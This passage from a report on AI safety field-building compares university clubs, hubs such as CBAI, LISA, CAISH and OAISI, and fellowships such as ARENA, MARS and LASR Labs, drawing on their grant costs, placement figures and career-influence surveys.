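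The results are harder to assess. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations after taking part in any of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for former participants, then checked each case by hand. Based on surveys and participants' histories, Kairos believes it was the main cause of a large fraction of these moves. But the total includes people from SPAR, which takes hundreds of participants a round, and Kairos gives no separate figure for Pathfinder. In a testimonial Kairos chose for its website, an organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas, in Brazil, guessed that without the programme his group would not exist, or would have had about a fifth of its impact.

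The UBC founders went through the mentoring scheme before their first year and recommend it. It helped them apply for funding, plan the year and set up the group's systems. But it could not provide the rooms, interested faculty and local employers they lacked. Someone on campus still has to approach professors, even with a mentor's advice by video call.

Remote support also did little at first for universities where nobody had come forward to start a group. Chin and Rodskog argue that the time a club takes often deters potential founders, as does the prospect of being known as the AI safety person on campus, usually alone. Their seeding project, which Kairos funds, helps such students find co-founders and apply to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, Chin and Rodskog are prepared to do some of the organising themselves or send volunteers from other clubs.

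Kairos is considering residencies where the best student organisers could learn from one another. Its plan for regional organisers suggests that even Kairos, the main provider of remote help, sees a need for some local staff. Organisations with full-time staff that want to run programmes for students can also apply directly to Coefficient Giving for separate funding, according to its *University Group Funding*.

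### Too few jobs for a club's members

Some critics think a club is the wrong model for AI safety. They argue that a club needs a community of regular members, but if fewer than 1% of them can get jobs in the field, most of the organisers' effort is wasted. They think it would be better to recruit a few strong candidates and send them to shared courses and workshops. The argument dates from a time when technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research drew about 100 applicants for each opening.

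Defenders of clubs replied that a high rejection rate is not very informative when job advertisements list few firm requirements and anyone can apply. General AI clubs do well at many universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Georgia Tech's effective altruism club already had more than 35 people in an AI safety course and was considering a separate club.

The 1% estimate now looks too low for a strong club. Georgia Tech's 15 placements equal 15% to 30% of its active members, or about 9% of the people it accepted that year. These are rough comparisons, and the placements include temporary fellowships as well as jobs. The field has also grown, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than 1,000 in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

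Competition for research jobs may get worse. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, but only around 300 people for other kinds of work. Employers struggle to find people who can run programmes and manage operations. Running a club is good practice for those jobs, so clubs may help with the shortage even if few members become researchers. So far, though, most Pathfinder participants have gone into research.

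Speed also matters to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. Kairos once thought its most promising participants would take one to three years to start making an impact, and it considered redirecting its work for that reason. It now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only a minority of participants, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder's case. Kairos attributes much of the change to people taking bigger risks, such as dropping out of university, which is a lot for a club to ask of a 20-year-old.

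In practice, Georgia Tech's organisers have accepted part of the criticism. They concentrate on a few committed people and are moving away from socials without a specific purpose. But they find those people through a course open to many more, and it is hard to see how they could recruit them without the course.

### Online courses as a substitute

BlueDot Impact's online courses raise another doubt about clubs. They have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety, though some would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours puts BlueDot's team at seven people. It is reasonable to ask why students should run their own smaller and probably less polished course, especially when Georgia Tech based its technical syllabus on BlueDot's.

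One argument for campus courses is that BlueDot turns many people away. In March 2025 it was accepting 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course. Selection is unreliable, so a local course gives good candidates a second chance. BlueDot has since added capacity, which weakens this argument, but it is most interested in experienced professionals. A student may be more willing to try a course that a friend recommends, and less bothered if it runs a little late.

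Organisers also believe that people engage more when they meet in person. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is prioritising in-person cohorts for this reason, and plans to have an organiser take each cohort out for coffee between the second and third sessions. The belief is plausible, and the online self-study groups did struggle. But about 75 of the club's 169 fellowship places in 2025–26 were online, and the organisers did not publish retention separately for the two formats, though they could easily compare them.

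The best argument for clubs over online courses is what happens outside the sessions. An online course can explain AI safety to a student in Atlanta as well as a club can, perhaps better, but the people running a club are more likely to notice that she would make a good organiser or to introduce her to a professor on campus. Clubs can also grow into something larger. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Clubs do not need to write their own curriculum to offer these benefits. UBC's organisers borrowed theirs, spent their money on dinner and kept more of their participants than they had been told to expect.

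## What the published costs and results show

All four hubs have received grants from Open Philanthropy, which are the best public evidence of what hubs cost. Hubs can have other income too. LISA, for example, charges many of its residents for desks, and Lightspeed Grants paid for part of its first six months.

### Grants to the four hubs

The table gives award dates for only some of the grants.

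| Hub | Amount | Awarded | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAI | $1,170,000 | October 2024 | Running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups |
| CBAI | $612,470 | — | Running costs and office of the MIT group |
| CBAI | $550,000 | — | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
| CBAI | $387,741 | — | Outreach and courses, including support for both groups |
| CBAI | $350,000 | — | 2025 summer research fellowship |
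| CBAI | $140,000 | May 2025 | Conference run by members of the Harvard group |
| CBAI | $78,000 | — | Workshop for organisers of university groups |
| CBAI | $42,807 | — | Cybersecurity bootcamp for students |
| CAISH | £164,884 | — | Salaries, events, fellowships and retreats |
| OAISI | £23,575 | — | Access to a shared office (two grants) |
| LISA | £640,000 | Probably November 2023 | Co-working space |
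| LISA | £563,600 | July 2024 | General support |
| LISA | £1,268,000 | March 2025 | General support |
| LISA | $237,000 | — | General support |

Open Philanthropy states a period for only one of these grants, the two-year grant of £640,000 for LISA's co-working space, so annual costs are hard to work out for the rest.

CBAI's grants total about $3.3 million, and at least 70% of that was for student groups. Open Philanthropy gave the largest sum for the running costs of both clubs and paid for the MIT club's office with a separate grant. The research fellowship accounts for about a tenth of the total.

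Clubs supported by a hub can still be expensive. The October 2024 grant, split evenly, comes to $585,000 for each club. Even if it had to cover two years, each club would have had more than $290,000 a year, about six times the average of $47,500 that Kairos's budget allows. The Harvard and MIT clubs have offices and run more programmes than most, so the money may be well spent, but their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary club would achieve with a hub's help.

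LISA has received about $3.4 million for an office and its staff, almost the same amount as CBAI. The latest grant is the largest, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*. In an early funding appeal, LISA estimated that staff wages and a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. Subsidising space for independent researchers and new organisations would raise the budget to $2.28 million, or $19,000 per researcher. These figures assume a full office. Wages and rent change little with the number of users, so the basic cost would be close to $20,000 per researcher if half the desks were empty.

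CAISH's grant is much smaller, at £164,884 (about $209,765 when Open Philanthropy made the grant). This is the original amount, and Open Philanthropy sometimes revises grants later. If CAISH's two full-time staff earned what it offered for a third position in early 2025, their salaries alone would have used up the grant in less than two years. CAISH also works from Meridian's office, so some of its costs may be in Meridian's accounts.

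OAISI's two grants, which Good Ventures last updated in September 2025, do not cover the ARBOx bootcamp, so the bootcamp must have other funding. An earlier Oxford group, the OxAI Safety Hub, received £10,540 from Open Philanthropy when it was new.

An office in a smaller AI safety community can cost less than LISA. Open Philanthropy gave Trajectory Labs 359,100 Canadian dollars, about US$250,000, for office space and community events in Toronto. That is still about as much as five campus groups would get in a year at Kairos's average.

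### The price of a fellowship place

CBAI advertised up to 15 places on its 2025 summer fellowship, for which it received $350,000, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*. If the grant covered the full cost and CBAI filled every place, each place cost about $23,000. With 12 fellows, each would have cost about $29,000.

The advertised benefits suggest the grant could have covered the whole programme. Each fellow got an $8,000 stipend for the two months and housing worth up to $2,500 a month, for a total of up to $13,000. For 15 fellows, that leaves about $155,000 of the grant for meals, computing, events and staff. CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a later job advertisement, lists a salary of $100,000 to $145,000 a year, so two managers at that rate would cost less than $50,000 for two months.

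The 2026 summer round must have cost considerably more. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists 30 places, so the $10,000 stipends alone would cost $300,000. Each fellow could also receive up to $10,000 in computing credits.

ARENA, the bootcamp at LISA, has its own funding. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, it received a grant in January 2025 that was later revised to £845,790. The grant probably paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh rounds. The sixth and seventh had 56 participants in total, so if the fifth was about as large as each of them, a place cost around £10,000 for up to five weeks. That is close to CBAI's cost per week, even though ARENA teaches a set curriculum and CBAI's fellows do original research. The true cost may be higher if LISA's own grants subsidise the space.

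MARS, the research fellowship run by Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), saves money by not paying participants, who work 8 to 15 hours a week or more. In 2025 CAISH offered mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and for weekly meetings after that. If those meetings lasted an hour each and ran for ten weeks, mentoring would cost about $600 a project, or $12,000 for 20 projects. Flights and accommodation for the in-person week probably cost more than mentoring.

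Kairos could fund an average campus group for a year with what two places on CBAI's 2025 fellowship cost. The comparison is a little unfair to CBAI, because its fellows work full time while many group members only attend a weekly discussion. But it shows that a fellowship has to achieve a lot per person to be the better use of money.

### What CBAI, CAISH and OAISI report

CBAI says its first summer fellows produced a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop and had papers accepted at ICLR. Both are leading machine learning conferences. In its invitation to the spring 2026 round, CBAI mentioned acceptance at NeurIPS but not the workshop. If this was the same paper, the invitation makes it sound more impressive than it was, since workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference.

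Some of the fellows went on to Goodfire, Redwood Research or Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts other organisations. Fellows also started a research group and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. CBAI doesn't say how many fellows did each of these things. The only figure it gives is that about half the fellows received funding to continue for one to four months, which would be seven or eight people in a full cohort. CBAI runs the extension programme itself, so the figure mainly reflects its own opinion of the fellows' work.

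MARS participants have published at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP, but the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) does not seem to have published the number of papers or the size of any cohort. CAISH advertised 20 or more projects for the fifth round, with teams of two to four, which suggests at least 40 to 80 participants. The third round ended in September 2025 and the fourth began that December, according to CAISH's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, so the total across rounds may now be well over 100. Five conference papers would be an excellent result for part-time volunteers if they came from the first 20 projects, but less so if they came from 60.

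Cambridge AI Safety Hub says on its website that people from its network work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, but it gives no numbers there either.

OAISI does not appear to have published how many people have completed ARBOx or what they did afterwards, though some of their work is public. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a final project by Julius Kamp, a participant in the fourth ARBOx. He tested whether Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B could control its internal states when told to think, or not to think, about a concept. He paired 50 concepts with 50 neutral sentences and generated 5,050 responses. The model strengthened a requested concept much more reliably than it suppressed an unwanted one. This is substantial work for a two-week course, but it may not be typical, because OAISI's best projects are the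 most likely to get noticed.

### What LISA and its programmes report

In its early funding appeal, LISA named employers that had hired its residents, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and listed five papers by people who worked mainly in its office. At least four of those papers appeared online in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so most of the research presumably predates the opening.

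A testimonial on LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* makes the stronger claim that MATS 4.1, a London phase of the mentored research programme, "would not have been possible without LISA". MATS had only one team member in London, so it needed help with an office. But both co-directors of MATS co-founded LISA and served on its board, so the praise is not independent. MATS might also have found another office if LISA had not existed.

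ARENA publishes more than most programmes. The 33 participants in its fourth round rated the value of being at LISA at 8.9 out of 10. When asked what they had gained most, they most often mentioned meeting talented people with similar interests. This supports running such courses in person, but it is weaker evidence for a permanent hub. Participants would have met one another in a rented classroom too, though not the researchers who work at LISA.

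Later participants also enjoyed the course. ARENA reports that the 27 people in the sixth round gave it 8.9 out of 10 and the 29 in the seventh gave it 9.7. These scores don't show whether participants changed jobs after their five weeks in London.

The figures on jobs are more useful. At the end of the fourth round, four people had full-time AI safety roles, and another 24 were applying for such roles or planned to. At the end of the fifth, eight people had confirmed offers of full-time technical work in AI safety, but ARENA adds that most of them already had those offers when the course began. So at most three can have got an offer during the course, and ARENA may not have been the reason. Few organisations publish this kind of detail about their own results, and without it the fifth round would look twice as successful as the fourth.

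LASR Labs, another programme at LISA, reports the highest placement rate, with 90% of its alumni having gone on to work in AI safety or security. It also says that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. LASR selects its own participants, and many of them might have found such work anyway. LISA provides the workplace and some of the contacts, but no one has published an estimate of how much of the 90% depends on that support.

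### The surveys of career influences

The best evidence for student groups comes from surveys that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran in 2020 and 2023. Team member Asya describes them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Each time, the team surveyed a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one question, the team asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path.

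In 2023, 82 of the 329 respondents (25%) named a university group, the most common answer. 80,000 Hours followed with 20%, then effective altruism conferences with 12% and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with 11%. Only six people named MATS. Asya does not give the 2020 figures, so the results can't show whether university groups were becoming more or less important.

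The answers do not separate student-run groups from groups with paid staff. A former Cambridge student could reasonably call CAISH a university group, since Cambridge SU lists it alongside student societies. The published figures also do not separate AI safety clubs from effective altruism clubs, which were more established when many of the respondents were students. In the career stories that Asya collected separately, three people had helped run effective altruism groups at university, and two had joined Harvard's AI safety group.

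The case of Adam, one of those two, shows how hard it is to assign credit, because several steps came between his first contact with the Harvard group and his job. He joined the group's reading course and made most of his close friends there. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then did MATS, a research fellowship, at Redwood and took time off from university to keep working there.

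The survey was also too early to measure hubs' influence fairly. CBAI began in late 2022 and LISA opened in September 2023, so very few respondents could have named either as a major influence. A new survey might give quite different results, because people have now had several years to spend time at hubs and in their fellowships.

The survey is also limited because the team mostly asked people who had stayed in the field. It shows that university groups matter to many people who enter the field, but not what share of a group's members do so. The groups were remarkably effective if 82 people came from a total of 1,000 members, and much less so if they came from 20,000, though the groups might still be worth their fairly low cost. The team ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, and 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation it was funding. That result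 is encouraging, but less so because the team had funded a large part of the field.

### Comparing hubs with clubs

None of these results clearly favours hubs or clubs. CBAI, CAISH and OAISI are all next to very selective universities, where students have many routes into AI safety research. The same staff at a less famous university could produce fewer placements, but the students they placed might have been less likely to find a position without the hub, because they would have had fewer alternatives.

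Fellowship results are also a poor measure of how well a hub supports local clubs, because fellows can come from elsewhere. CBAI offered free housing to fellows from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, and Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) invited economics students at Columbia, in New York, to join MARS. If one of those students publishes a paper, CAISH can count it as a success, even though Cambridge's students have gained nothing and a club at Columbia may have done the early work. Judging CBAI's support for the Harvard and MIT clubs would require data from the clubs themselves, such as how many members stay and what they do after graduating.

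Several organisations can count the same person as a success. ARENA counts people who went on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its successes, and all three have run programmes at LISA. In winter 2024, most of the MATS fellows who extended their research did so from LISA's office, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. Someone who takes ARENA, joins LASR Labs and then gets a job at Apollo Research could appear in both programmes' results and in LISA's. Each may have helped, but adding their figures together would count one new researcher three times.

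Hubs and clubs share staff too. In *mentorship*, Verdun lists jobs as a research manager at CBAI, technical development lead for the Harvard club, and instructor in ARENA's curriculum at the MIT club. If he teaches a student who later becomes a CBAI fellow, it would be hard to divide the credit between the club and the hub.

Cost estimates depend heavily on what would have happened without the program. ARENA's fourth round had a grant of £245,895, or about £61,000 for each of the four people in full-time roles at the end. If three of them would have found such work anyway, the cost per additional person was four times as high. If the course later led to jobs for some of the 24 people who were applying or planning to apply, the cost was lower. Estimates for campus groups depend on the same question, including any based on Georgia Tech's 15 or more placements.

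Better evidence would not be very expensive to collect. Fellowships could ask about job offers at the start, as ARENA evidently did, and check a year later what happened to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. When a hub opens in a city that already has a campus group, the group could publish its attendance and placements for the years before and after it opens. Even two or three such cases would be more informative than another list of employers.
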